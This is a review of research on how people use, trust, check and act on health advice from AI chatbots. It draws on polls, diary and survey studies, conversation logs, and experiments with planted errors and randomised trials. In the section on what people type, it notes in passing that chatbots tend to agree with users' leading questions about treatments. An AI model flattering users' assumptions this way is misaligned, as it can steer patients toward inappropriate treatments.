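KFF found that 42% of people who asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a professional, and neither did 58% of those who asked about mental health. Young adults were less likely to follow up. Among all adults under 30, 36% had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had done so without seeing a doctor afterwards, which is more than half of those who asked.

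These figures don't show that chatbots kept people away from doctors, because people may ask about things that don't need an appointment, such as how much protein is in lentils, or ask what their doctor meant after an appointment.

West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* reports that 14 percent of recent users said AI advice had led them not to see a provider they otherwise would have seen. To answer, they had to guess what they would have done without the chatbot, and people aren't very good at that. The question also doesn't distinguish between skipping an unnecessary visit and dangerously delaying care.

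Raynes and Maese convert the 14% into about 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. If 14 million is 14% of recent users, there are about 100 million recent users, but West Health (2026) puts the 25% of adults who have used AI for health at just over 66 million. Perhaps the larger group includes people who only read AI summaries in search results. 14% of 66 million would be about 9 million.

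In *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Alateeq, Alruhaimi and colleagues (2026) analysed survey answers from 403 adults in Saudi Arabia who had used AI for health, most of them recruited through social media in the spring of 2026 and the rest that summer. Twenty-two percent had postponed a visit because of reassurance from the AI, and 25% had sought care on its advice. This suggests that, at least in this group, chatbots lead people to seek care about as often as they lead them to delay it. The respondents were not typical of the country, since 16% had a doctorate and 18% worked in healthcare.

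Either effect could be good or bad, depending on who seeks care and who stays at home. Neither Alateeq and colleagues nor the American pollsters assessed whether the decisions were medically sound.

### Checking answers and following them

There is much less evidence on how often people check. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Only 63 had used a chatbot for health information. Of these, 12 (19%) had cross-checked the information and 30 (48%) had followed the advice. Both percentages were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums or social media.

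At least 18 of the 30 people who followed a chatbot's advice (three in five) did so without checking it against another source, since only 12 people checked.

Yun and Bickmore plausibly interpret the lower rate of following chatbot advice as a sign of caution, but users may also have asked mostly minor or general questions, which would have given them less advice to follow and less reason to check it. With only 63 users, the true share who checked could be from about 11% to 30%, even if they were a random sample. The survey is best treated as an early baseline because fewer people asked chatbots about health at the time and fewer answers came with links.

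The large polls of 2026 add little evidence on how often people check chatbot answers. KFF's summary of its May poll suggests that social media and AI users are confident they can tell true information from false, and that this may be why few of them validate it. But KFF asked about checking only among people who used social media for health. Of these, 36% followed up with a doctor every time or most of the time, and 35% consulted another online source that often. These figures don't show how often chatbot users check the answers they get.

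KFF asked people how confident they were that they could tell true health information from false when it came from AI tools. Of those who used AI for health at least monthly, 69% were very or somewhat confident, compared with 51% of those who used it occasionally or never. Regular users may have learned something from practice, or confident people may be more willing to use chatbots. KFF didn't test whether anyone's confidence was justified.

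Patients with rare diseases may check more than most, because their doctors often know little about the condition. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, Blease, Jones and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 people, mostly parents of a child with a rare disease, through American patient organisations. Sixty-three had used AI tools in connection with the disease. In written comments, some described asking for sources and reading them, or putting the same question to two or more chatbots. One had found references that mixed up authors, titles and journals. Another noticed that a chatbot had misread the type of mutation in a genetic report, an error few patients could have caught.

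Blease and colleagues see these habits as evidence that patients use AI judiciously. But three-quarters of the respondents had a university degree, the comments came from those who chose to write them, and the survey does not show how many people checked. The researchers also note that people did much of their checking online or by comparing chatbots, without a clinician.

### Checking when the stakes are high

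In their September 2026 review of 27 studies, Alon and Levkovich offer one explanation for low rates of checking. In several of the studies, people said they compared answers or asked a clinician when more was at stake or when they doubted the source. Otherwise, they often didn't check. Alon and Levkovich describe checking as occasional rather than routine, which fits what Wardle and colleagues heard in their think-aloud sessions.

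A low overall rate of checking therefore doesn't show that a patient is careless, because she may still check most of the answers about serious matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she checks 80% of those answers and 10% of the rest. If one question in ten is serious, she checks 17% of all answers, close to the share of users who checked in Yun and Bickmore's survey.

This strategy works only if patients can tell which questions are serious. The woman in Antalya who had diarrhoea during cancer treatment may not have been able to tell. Patients may also not check a wrong answer if it makes a symptom sound harmless.

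Patients can also check a chatbot's answers more easily when it shows its sources. Concerns about credibility and trust were the most common barrier to use in the review, appearing in 13 of the 27 studies. Alon and Levkovich found that missing or confusing citations often contributed to these concerns. Only five studies reported on features that help people check, such as visible sources or a way to save an answer and return to it.

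### Why surveys disagree about trust

Alon and Levkovich warn that the studies in their review measured different things under similar names. The recent surveys that ask about trust have the same problem, and their results differ widely.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KFF, February to March 2026 | People who had asked AI about physical health in the past year | 69% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information |
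| Gallup | People who had used AI for health in the past 30 days | 33% trusted its accuracy, 33% were neutral, 34% distrusted it |
| Alateeq and colleagues | People who had used AI for health | Average of 2.7 out of 5 for trust in its accuracy |
| Blease and colleagues | Patients and parents, including non-users | 39% found it less trustworthy than traditional sources, 29% equally so, 6% more so |

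The gap between the KFF and Gallup results is smaller than it looks because KFF counted "a fair amount" as trust, while Gallup offered a neutral answer that a third of people chose. If all of Gallup's neutral respondents had said "a fair amount", its share of people expressing trust would have been 66%, almost the same as KFF's. Many users seem to trust AI moderately. Gallup found that only 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of what AI told them.

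People use chatbots often even when they only moderately trust them. In the Saudi survey, 49% of respondents asked AI about health more than five times a month. They rated the tools 3.4 for ease of use and 2.7 for trust in accuracy on a five-point scale. After using AI, 40% treated or managed the problem themselves. A person can reasonably act on an answer she only half trusts if the action is easy and safe, such as resting or drinking more water, but the survey didn't record what people did.

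KFF also found that 69% of users trusted AI for health information, compared with 18% of people who hadn't used it for physical health. This comparison, like those between heavy and light users, can't show whether using a chatbot builds trust.

### Telling the doctor

In the rare-disease survey, 90 of the 115 respondents (78%) had not discussed AI-generated information with a clinician. But 52 of the 115 had never used AI tools for the disease, so most of them would have had nothing to discuss. Twenty-three respondents said they had discussed it with one. If all 23 were among the 63 users, 37% of users had told a clinician.

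The Saudi result is similar. Alateeq and colleagues surveyed only users, and 66% of the 383 who answered the question had not told their doctor or another health professional about their use. Results from two quite different groups therefore suggest that about a third of users disclose. Neither sample was random, and some people may not have seen a doctor since they asked the chatbot.

Clinicians' reactions differed between the two surveys. In the rare-disease survey, 14 of the 23 people who had raised the subject described the clinician as supportive and 9 as sceptical. In the Saudi survey, about one in five of those who told a professional received encouragement, more than a quarter received a warning, and about half got no comment. Ding and Wang's interviewees in China mostly remembered constructive responses, so patients elsewhere may have more reason than they did to expect an unsupportive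 response.

A doctor who says nothing when a patient mentions using a chatbot may be short of time or unsure what to advise. But the patient then loses much of the benefit of disclosure, because they still don't learn whether the chatbot was right.

### What people type

In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) searched two large public collections of chatbot conversations for people seeking health information. They used an AI model to filter out homework, fiction and other unrelated material, then sorted the remaining messages with a scheme they had developed with two clinicians. The resulting dataset, HealthChat-11K, contains about 11,000 English conversations and 25,000 user messages.

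Most of the conversations were short, with 55% containing a single user message and only 18% containing four or more. Users asked for information almost four times as often as they did anything else, such as describing their problem or asking the chatbot to clarify. The exception was mental health, where people often began by explaining what was troubling them.

People who did give details sometimes gave them late. One asked how to lower a lab value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done about it. A doctor would normally ask about this early on, but a chatbot may just answer the question as written, and the missing facts can make its advice less accurate. Paruchuri and colleagues give examples of this but don't say how common it is. Many prompts in the American and Indian diary study also lacked personal context, though a general question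 may not need any.

Users also put their own ideas into their questions. Someone might ask whether a certain drug will work for her condition instead of asking what the best treatment is. About 23% of the messages asking for treatment recommendations were leading questions like this, which matter because chatbots tend to agree with their users. Two clinicians checked 75 of these questions for inappropriate treatments, such as a particular dose of a herb that isn't an accepted treatment. One clinician identified 26 and the other 28, but they agreed on only 18.

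Only about 2% of the conversations contained any negative reaction, such as disagreement or distress, and many of these conversations ended soon afterwards. The records do not show whether users were satisfied in the other 98%, because a person who distrusts an answer can close the window and ask someone else without saying so.

Paruchuri and colleagues chose not to analyse the chatbots' replies because the collections are old. People may have been more guarded if they knew their conversations would become public, and some who appeared to be patients may have been students or researchers.

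### What the companies count

Microsoft's records are newer and much larger. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with the Copilot chatbot from January 2026, excluding business and educational accounts. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States. To protect privacy, software removed identifying details and an AI model wrote a short summary of each conversation, so the researchers never read the originals.

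| Purpose of the conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| General health information | 40.7% |
| Research and academic work | 11.6% |
| Symptoms and health concerns | 10.9% |
| Medical paperwork | 9.8% |
| Fitness and lifestyle | 9.0% |
| Managing a condition | 8.0% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 3.9% |
| Finding and arranging care | 3.1% |
| Insurance and costs | 2.7% |
| Health apps and devices | 0.4% |

Only about 19% of the conversations were clearly about the symptoms or condition of the user or of someone the user was asking for. One in seven of these was on behalf of someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent. Costa-Gomes and colleagues argue that the true share of personal questions is higher, because a person who asks how a drug works may be about to take it. They are probably right, but a summary can't show which of these people were patients.

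Within the symptom category, a third of the conversations were about new or unexpected symptoms, 15% about recurring ones and 13% about lab results or scans. Questions about symptoms and emotional wellbeing made up a larger share in the evening and at night. Some of this increase may only reflect less office and academic work at those hours.

OpenAI's report gives less detail on what people ask than on how many ask. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare, and one in four of its more than 800 million regular users does so each week. Dividing a week's total of 280 million daily users by the roughly 200 million people who ask that week gives a rough average of 1.4 days per person. The Chinese diarists, who were ill and were paid to report their consultations, used a chatbot on more than five days a week.

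Both companies have a commercial interest in how readers interpret these numbers. In its report, OpenAI calls ChatGPT an important ally for patients and asks the US government for a clearer route to approve AI medical devices for consumers. Both of the report's patient stories end well. In one, ChatGPT warns a woman that her mother's sudden loss of vision could signal a stroke, and the mother gets to hospital and recovers most of her sight. TechTarget noted that Microsoft announced a product called Copilot Health soon after publishing its own report.

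This interest probably affects the emphasis more than the counts. OpenAI stresses that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. If conversations were spread evenly around the clock, 62.5% would fall outside those nine hours. People sleep for part of the remaining time, so the figure suggests a preference for evenings, but many people are at work during the day. Costa-Gomes and colleagues say that a "substantial share" of queries concerns navigating healthcare systems, but finding care and dealing with insurance together make up about 6%.

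### Whether any record follows one patient

None of these three sources follows one person over weeks. Paruchuri et al. and Costa-Gomes et al. treat each conversation as a separate case, so a patient's question about a cough on Monday and her question about antibiotics on Thursday would count as two unrelated conversations. OpenAI counts returning users but doesn't publish what the same person asked from one week to the next.

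The companies could probably link one user's sessions through her account, but this would raise privacy problems. Microsoft's researchers did not try to identify users or draw conclusions about individuals. Even a linked record would not show what happened at her appointment, whether she took her tablets, or what her doctor thought of the chatbot's advice.

The conversations that the Chinese diarists attached to their entries come closer, because each is from a known patient and accompanies her account of what she did that day. Cao and colleagues did not analyse these conversations in detail.

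## Experiments on whether people notice wrong answers

The diaries and surveys did not show whether patients trust wrong answers less than right ones. Researchers can test this by planting errors and changing one feature at a time, such as the chatbot's tone, to see how people respond.

A feature improves calibration only if it widens the gap between how people treat right and wrong answers. A friendly tone that makes people believe every answer a little more increases trust but doesn't help them spot errors.

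### Hospital summaries with planted errors

Ahmed and colleagues used GPT-4o to write versions of five sets of discharge instructions, the written directions a hospital gives patients when they go home. Some participants saw an accurate version, while others saw one with deliberate errors in important medical details, three in the first experiment and six in the second. In half the cases, bold type highlighted key passages.

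The original instructions appeared beside the AI version, so participants could find the errors by comparing the two texts, which took patience more than medical knowledge. A patient at home rarely has a correct text to compare with the chatbot's reply, so errors should have been easier to catch in this experiment than in ordinary use.

The first experiment had 338 participants, nearly all of them business students aged 30 or under, who earned course credit. The second had 563 American workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and they earned 50 cents each. Participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 5 and filled in a questionnaire about learned dependency, also scored from 1 to 5.

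Both groups trusted the correct versions more, but this trust gap was smaller among people with higher dependency scores. For each extra point of dependency, the gap was 0.399 points smaller among the students and 0.459 points smaller among the online workers.

### Working through the numbers

Calculating the gap for a particular person requires knowing what a dependency score of zero means in each analysis. Ahmed and colleagues write that they mean-centred the scores in both experiments, subtracting the average so that zero represents an average user. The published results fit this description in the second experiment but not in the first.

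In the first experiment, the estimated effect of accuracy on trust is 2.107 points, with a 95% interval from 1.34 to 2.88. That interval is too wide for 2.107 to be the gap for an average student, because trust scores would need a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, and the maximum possible on a scale from 1 to 5 is 2. The interval makes sense if 2.107 is the gap for a hypothetical student with a raw dependency score of zero, which is below the lowest possible score. In the second experiment, the interval is narrow (0.115 to 0.290), as expected for an average user.

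The trust gap is therefore:

students: 2.107 − 0.399 × dependency score

online workers: 0.203 − 0.459 × (dependency score − average score)

| | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Low-dependency user | 1.31 (score of 2) | 0.66 (one point below average) |
| High-dependency user | 0.51 (score of 4) | −0.26 (one point above average) |

A student with a low dependency score trusted a correct version 1.31 points more than a wrong one, while a student with a high score trusted it only half a point more. Among the online workers, a user with a high score appears to have trusted the wrong version slightly more than the correct one. This reversal comes from fitting a straight line to the scores, so it is safer to conclude that these users showed no sign of telling the two apart.

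The gap between trust in correct and wrong versions also narrowed differently in the two groups as dependency rose. Among the students, each extra point of dependency went with 0.28 points more trust in wrong versions and 0.12 points less in correct ones. Among the online workers, each extra point went with 0.82 points more trust in wrong versions and 0.36 points more in correct ones. The online workers' pattern fits the idea of an uncritical user better than the students' does.

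### Problems with the two scales

Accuracy mattered less in the second experiment, even though the wrong versions had twice as many errors. The trust questionnaire may explain this. Ahmed and colleagues dropped items that fitted poorly with the rest and kept four for the second experiment, two of which were "I trust AI tools" and "AI tools are trustworthy". Someone who has just found six errors in one summary might still agree with both, because they are about AI tools in general.

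Statements of trust also overlap with dependency, since people who rely on AI tools will usually say they trust them. In the first experiment, the trust and dependency scales overlapped so much that Ahmed and colleagues couldn't show that the scales measured different things. They could show this for the longer scales in the second experiment.

Careless answers could produce the same pattern. A worker who rushes through the task and agrees with every statement will get a high dependency score and a high trust score, whether the summary is right or wrong. Only about 1% of participants gave the same answer to every item on a scale, but that figure would leave out anyone who alternated between "agree" and "strongly agree".

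The researchers didn't ask participants to point out the errors, because they thought asking would affect the trust ratings. A low rating could therefore come from someone who had spotted a wrong dose or someone who disliked the writing.

### Does heavy use weaken judgment?

Ahmed and colleagues randomly decided who saw errors, so their experiments are good evidence that errors lower trust. They measured dependency on AI only once, by questionnaire, and didn't try to create it. Habitual users distinguished less well between right and wrong summaries, but this doesn't show that weeks of use made anyone worse at it.

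People who are already trusting may use AI more. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) surveyed 934 people and found that those who trusted AI more also used it more often, even after adjusting for age, education and several other differences. The link was moderate (0.31 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), and trust could lead to more use or use could lead to more trust. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who used AI for emotional support, 11 participants recalled using it more often as their trust grew.

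Participants in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults understand AI dependence, named chronic use itself as one cause of dependence. Both accounts could be true if trust encourages use and use then becomes automatic. But both studies report people's own explanations of their behaviour, and neither tested whether participants could still spot a wrong answer.

Studies that follow the same people over time are more informative. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) tracked 114 people for over a year. Their average self-rated dependence rose from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20, while their positive and negative feelings about AI both weakened. So people can become more dependent on AI without becoming more enthusiastic about it. P08's diary showed a different pattern, as she came to see her chatbot as an old friend. The rise in dependence across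 the study was small, though, and the average stayed near the bottom of the scale.

Longer use can also make people more critical. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students reported their trust in GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes computer code, soon after first trying it and again after a longer project.

| | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
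|---|---|---|---|
| After first use | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| After extended use | 39% | 24% | 37% |

Programmers often discover a wrong answer when their program fails to run. A patient who follows wrong advice about diet may never discover the error, so she has less reason to lose trust in the chatbot. Relying on chatbots out of habit is therefore plausibly more dangerous in health than in programming, but nobody has compared the two directly.

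It is also unclear whether asking a chatbot about an illness for a month would count as dependency. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about AI use, describes a dependency scale that appears to have supplied 11 of the 17 items in Ahmed and colleagues' second experiment. The scale measures, among other things, how much AI preoccupies a person's thoughts. The invented patient with the chest pain could ask 40 questions in a month, stop when she recovered, and never score high on preoccupation.

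To find out whether regular use weakens judgment or people with weaker judgment are more likely to become regular users, researchers could randomly assign patients to use a chatbot daily for several weeks or not at all, and test how well both groups notice planted errors before and after. If regular use weakens judgment, only the daily users should get worse. Ahmed and colleagues also call for studies that follow the same users over time.

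### A warm tone

Yazan and colleagues tested whether a friendly chatbot makes people less careful. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biodiversity and internet law, but not health. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a button to search the web, or use any other source.

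About half of the participants used a neutral chatbot. The others used a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to keep talking.

People had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer when it came from the warm chatbot rather than the neutral one. If someone had a 40% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, for example, they would have about a 57% chance with the warm one. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance.

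However, the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right. It narrowly reached statistical significance for wrong answers and narrowly missed it for right ones, which is not good evidence that warmth works differently in the two cases. The simplest reading is that warmth made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. That still does harm when the answer is wrong, though participants with the warm chatbot weren't clearly less accurate overall, and some may have switched from one wrong option to another.

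Neither the chatbot's warmth nor the correctness of its answers detectably changed whether people checked them. Most people were consistent across questions. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. This suggests that patients may not single out the answers that most need checking, although the wrong answers in this experiment were chosen to sound plausible.

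People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites. They were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if they tended to accept its answers. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something participants had before the experiment, but they measured it after the six questions. Low trust may have led people to check answers, but finding errors when they checked may also have lowered their trust.

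Yazan and colleagues also recommend checking with another AI tool, because people who did this were more accurate. In their analysis, however, people who generally consulted more AI sources did better than others, but they did no better on the questions where they consulted more than usual, so they may just have been more careful or skilled.

### Confident wording and disclaimers

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, to judge 15 short exchanges between a user and a medical chatbot. The exchanges covered chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. The researchers themselves judged ten of the chatbot's answers accurate and five inaccurate, and no clinician reviewed the answers.

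Accuracy had by far the clearest effect. Participants trusted inaccurate advice about two points less than accurate advice on a seven-point scale. But they found some errors much harder to spot than others. Only 11% accepted an answer that told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", while 36% accepted one that attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration. The headache answer gave an everyday explanation and sensible-sounding advice to rest and drink water, which a worried patient might welcome.

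The researchers had meant eight answers to sound confident and seven to sound tentative, but participants barely noticed the difference. The published ratings of how confident the answers sounded averaged 4.9 out of 7 for the "confident" answers and 5.0 for the "tentative" ones. These ratings differed much more by accuracy, averaging 5.4 for accurate answers and 4.0 for inaccurate ones. Participants may have called an answer confident when they meant that it sounded right.

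Tentative wording may even make a wrong answer easier to accept. The two inaccurate answers with tentative wording fooled more people (27% and 36%) than the three with confident wording (11% to 22%). But the answers also concerned different symptoms, which could explain the difference. Each combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimer appeared in only one or a few exchanges, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

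Disclaimers, such as a reminder that the chatbot can't diagnose, had no consistent effect on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Among the seven answers with a disclaimer, the share who would seek one ranged from 50% for a rash to 89% for the bad heartburn advice. Four of the inaccurate answers had no disclaimer. For three of them, 74% to 88% of people still wanted a second opinion, probably because of the advice itself. For the fourth, about a child's fever, only 41% did, although 71% disagreed that the advice was accurate. Some may have rejected it without feeling they needed to ask anyone else.

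Only one of the five inaccurate answers came with a disclaimer, so the study provides very little evidence on whether disclaimers protect people from errors. Participants were also reporting what they would do about someone else's invented symptoms. Those who had used a chatbot for medical advice before were no more trusting than those who hadn't. This doesn't support the idea that use increases trust, but a yes-or-no question about past use is a crude measure of habit.

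### Personas and links to sources

In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) measured whether people opened a chatbot's sources. They had 57 people click through a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health. One version of the chatbot was friendly, with jokes and emojis, and the other was scientific, with statistics and technical terms. One of the chatbot's three replies contained a false statement, and the pages it linked to had the correct information.

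Participants could catch the error by opening a link, which took one click, and they earned a small bonus for each correct answer to questions about the topic. Even so, 38 of the 57 (67%) opened no links. This makes the low rates of checking that people report in surveys easier to believe.

Degachi and colleagues found that the persona alone didn't affect how many different links people opened. The friendly version did seem to make people load the source pages more often, but this result depends heavily on a few people. Four participants made more than 20 visits each, and together they accounted for at least 84 of the roughly 203 visits.

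The statistical method also casts doubt on the result, because it assumes that the variance of the visit counts is about equal to their mean. Here the variance was about 58 and the mean 3.6, and with counts this uneven, the method makes chance differences look significant. The researchers also estimated 18 quantities from only 57 people, including how the effect of persona varied with health literacy and attitudes to AI. Their suggestion that designers could use personas to encourage checking needs to be tested in a much larger study.

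The two personas didn't differ clearly in how much people trusted the chatbot, how often they agreed with it or how accurate they were. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

One participant was satisfied because the chatbot had supplied links to sources, but admitted to not double-checking them. Another used chatbots to get information in one place and would use Google to visit other pages. Links can make people trust an answer more without opening them. Wardle and colleagues' participants worried when ChatGPT gave no sources, and adding links may relieve that worry even if nobody checks whether the pages support the answer.

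### Advice from a human nurse or an AI nurse

A patient may also trust advice because of who seems to be giving it. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults the same advice under different names. It came from a licensed human nurse, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT. Participants read a conversation about diet and cholesterol and another about chest pain, and rated how credible the advice was from 1 to 5. (A third, about freezing eggs, tested political slant.)

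| | Average credibility |
|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 |
| Advice that matched common sense | 3.46 |
| Advice that went against common sense | 3.12 |

People found the human nurse more credible than the AI nurse or ChatGPT, but the medical label gave the AI nurse no advantage over ChatGPT. Whether the advice matched people's expectations mattered about as much as who gave it. All of the advice about diet and chest pain was meant to be accurate, so people who doubted the surprising advice were leaning towards relying on it too little, and the experiment can't show how well they would have spotted errors.

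The penalty for surprising advice was larger for chest pain (0.48 points) than for diet (0.20). In the chest-pain scenario, the surprising advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. It is sensible to want more evidence before accepting that. But relying on common sense is risky for patients because they can miss errors that fit what they already believe, as many of Denecke and Gabarron's participants did with the eye-strain answer.

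Experience with AI was associated with higher ratings of competence and goodwill for all three sources, including the human nurse. If using AI mainly built trust in AI, the difference should have been larger for the AI sources. The result fits better with the idea that people who use AI more also tend to be more trusting, or to give higher ratings, in general.

People who were sceptical of doctors and confident in managing their own health tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18), and they showed no such tendency when rating ChatGPT. If the pattern holds for real patients, some of the people most willing to believe a medical chatbot may also be the least likely to check its advice with a doctor.

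### Marking where the chatbot is unsure

Ahmed and colleagues found that bold type made no clear difference to trust in either experiment. In the second, it marked all six places where the wrong versions had errors. But the average effect on trust is a poor test of highlighting, because if bold type helped people notice both errors and accurate details, it would lower trust in wrong summaries and raise it in correct ones, and the two changes could cancel out. The main results don't include a direct test of whether highlighting widened the gap in trust between correct and wrong summaries across all participants. They show no sign that it helped dependent users in particular, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

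Bold type also doesn't show readers which statements are doubtful. Ahmed and colleagues suggest testing displays that do. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) had already tested three. The researchers gave 192 American graduates eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer that was right half of the time. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the AI's uncertainty, shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step in its reasoning, or red shading on individual words. Everyone could open links and search the web before choosing between two possible answers.

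| Display | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% |
| Shading on words | 89% | 57% |

People who saw no uncertainty had an over-reliance rate of 52% and an under-reliance rate of 17%. They followed right answers much more often than wrong ones, so they weren't accepting everything. But with only two options, someone who guessed would also agree with about half of the wrong answers.

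Shading on words, which was meant to make people more careful, raised agreement with both right and wrong answers by about six percentage points. Scores for each reasoning step did not change agreement, but participants checked less. The chance that a participant opened a link for a question fell from 56% to 32%, and the chance of a web search fell from 34% to 25%. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarized the key information. None of the displays improved accuracy.

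A basic weakness of these displays was that their uncertainty scores came from the AI model itself. Models often assign high confidence to wrong answers, so a reader who looked only at the marked words or steps could miss the error. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used realistic scores of this kind. A display that reliably marked mistakes might work better, but patients don't yet have one.

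### Which cues improved calibration

None of the cues in these experiments clearly made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though several changed how much people trusted or checked answers in general.

| Cue | Effect on trust, agreement or checking | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | More agreement, probably with right and wrong answers alike | None shown |
| Shading on uncertain words | More agreement with right and wrong answers | None shown |
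| Scores for each reasoning step | Less checking | None shown |
| One uncertainty score | Less confidence in one's own answer | None shown |
| Bold type | No clear effect on trust | None shown, but not tested directly for everyone |
| Friendly or scientific persona | Possibly more page visits with the friendly one | None shown in a small study |
| Human nurse's name | More trust | Not tested |
| Tentative wording, disclaimers | No consistent effect | Not tested properly |

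The most promising result comes from Yazan and colleagues' experiment, in which people with higher chatbot literacy were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and not clearly less accurate when it was right. They didn't check more often, so they may have been better at weighing what they found. But the researchers measured literacy by asking people how familiar they were with terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt". People who know these terms may differ from others in many ways, and teaching patients the terms wouldn't necessarily help them recognize a wrong dose.

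## Randomized trials of what people do after consulting a chatbot

People can agree with a chatbot's advice without acting on it, so researchers have to give them time to act and then contact them again to find out whether they followed it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this with a large sample of the British public in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*.

### Advice that people said they followed

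In July 2025, the researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each participant chose a subject (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about it, and talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine versions of the chatbot. Eight versions discussed the participant's own problem and differed in whether their instructions stressed safety, asked for specific advice, or included the participant's personal details. The ninth, for the control group, talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 95% of the participants came back and reported whether they had followed the advice.

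| Group | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Discussed a personal problem | 75.6% |
| Discussed a hobby or interest | 59.5% |
| Personal problem, chatbot had personal details | 77.7% |
| Personal problem, chatbot had no personal details | 73.6% |
| Talked about health | 73.0% |
| Talked about relationships | 70.5% |
| Talked about careers | 64.8% |

People who talked about health were clearly more likely to follow the advice than those who talked about careers. (All three subjects have lower figures than the overall 75.6%, perhaps because the analysis by subject covers a different set of 1,698 people, whom software sorted by what they had actually discussed.)

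The control group shows how readily people report following any advice, even about a hobby, but not what people with a health problem would have done without a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 poor sleepers to go to bed earlier, and 50 of them would have done so anyway. If 75 later report following the advice, the chatbot changed what 25 of them did. Participants also reported their own behavior, and some may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped to hear that.

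People followed serious advice about as often as trivial advice. An AI model rated how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each conversation's main suggestion was, and more than 60% of participants followed even the highest-stakes suggestions. Among people whose problem was very severe, 62% followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences, and call for stronger safeguards from developers.

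Following advice 75% of the time would be dangerous if people followed bad advice as readily as good advice, but the study can't test this. A second AI model screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful before the participant saw it. Even without the screening, an estimate of over-reliance would have been very rough, because only 0.09% of the replies were potentially harmful and only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen one. The 75% therefore describes how often people followed advice that was nearly all acceptable, at least by the screening model's standards. Those standards were somewhat uncertain, because the professionals whose ratings trained the model often disagreed. The model also screened only for harm, so a useless but harmless suggestion would have passed.

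Giving the chatbot access to personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice by about four percentage points. The details may have made the advice fit people's lives better, or only made it more persuasive. A chatbot that has talked to a patient for weeks could know much more about her than this one learned from questionnaires, and Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect could then be larger.

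Advice on a personal problem did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of mood, anxiety, sleep and other aspects of well-being, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who had followed their advice had improved more than those who hadn't, but this was also true in the hobby group, so they may just have been more motivated to change something in their lives.

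Well-being is a limited measure of whether health advice worked. A person who follows advice to have a mole examined may feel worse for two weeks but still be much better off. The researchers also didn't recruit people who were ill, and most participants brought fairly minor problems.

### The same models with and without a user

Luettgau and colleagues measured whether people followed advice, but not whether it led them to the right decision. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a University of Oxford trial, measured whether people decided correctly. The researchers gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK. In one, a young man developed a severe headache after a night out. In another, a new mother was constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what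 to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three general-purpose models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to join a control group. People in the control group could use any source, and most chose a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition (the level of care to seek) in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on disposition and significantly worse on conditions, where the control group reached 47%, according to *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, an account of the trial by the German technology site heise.

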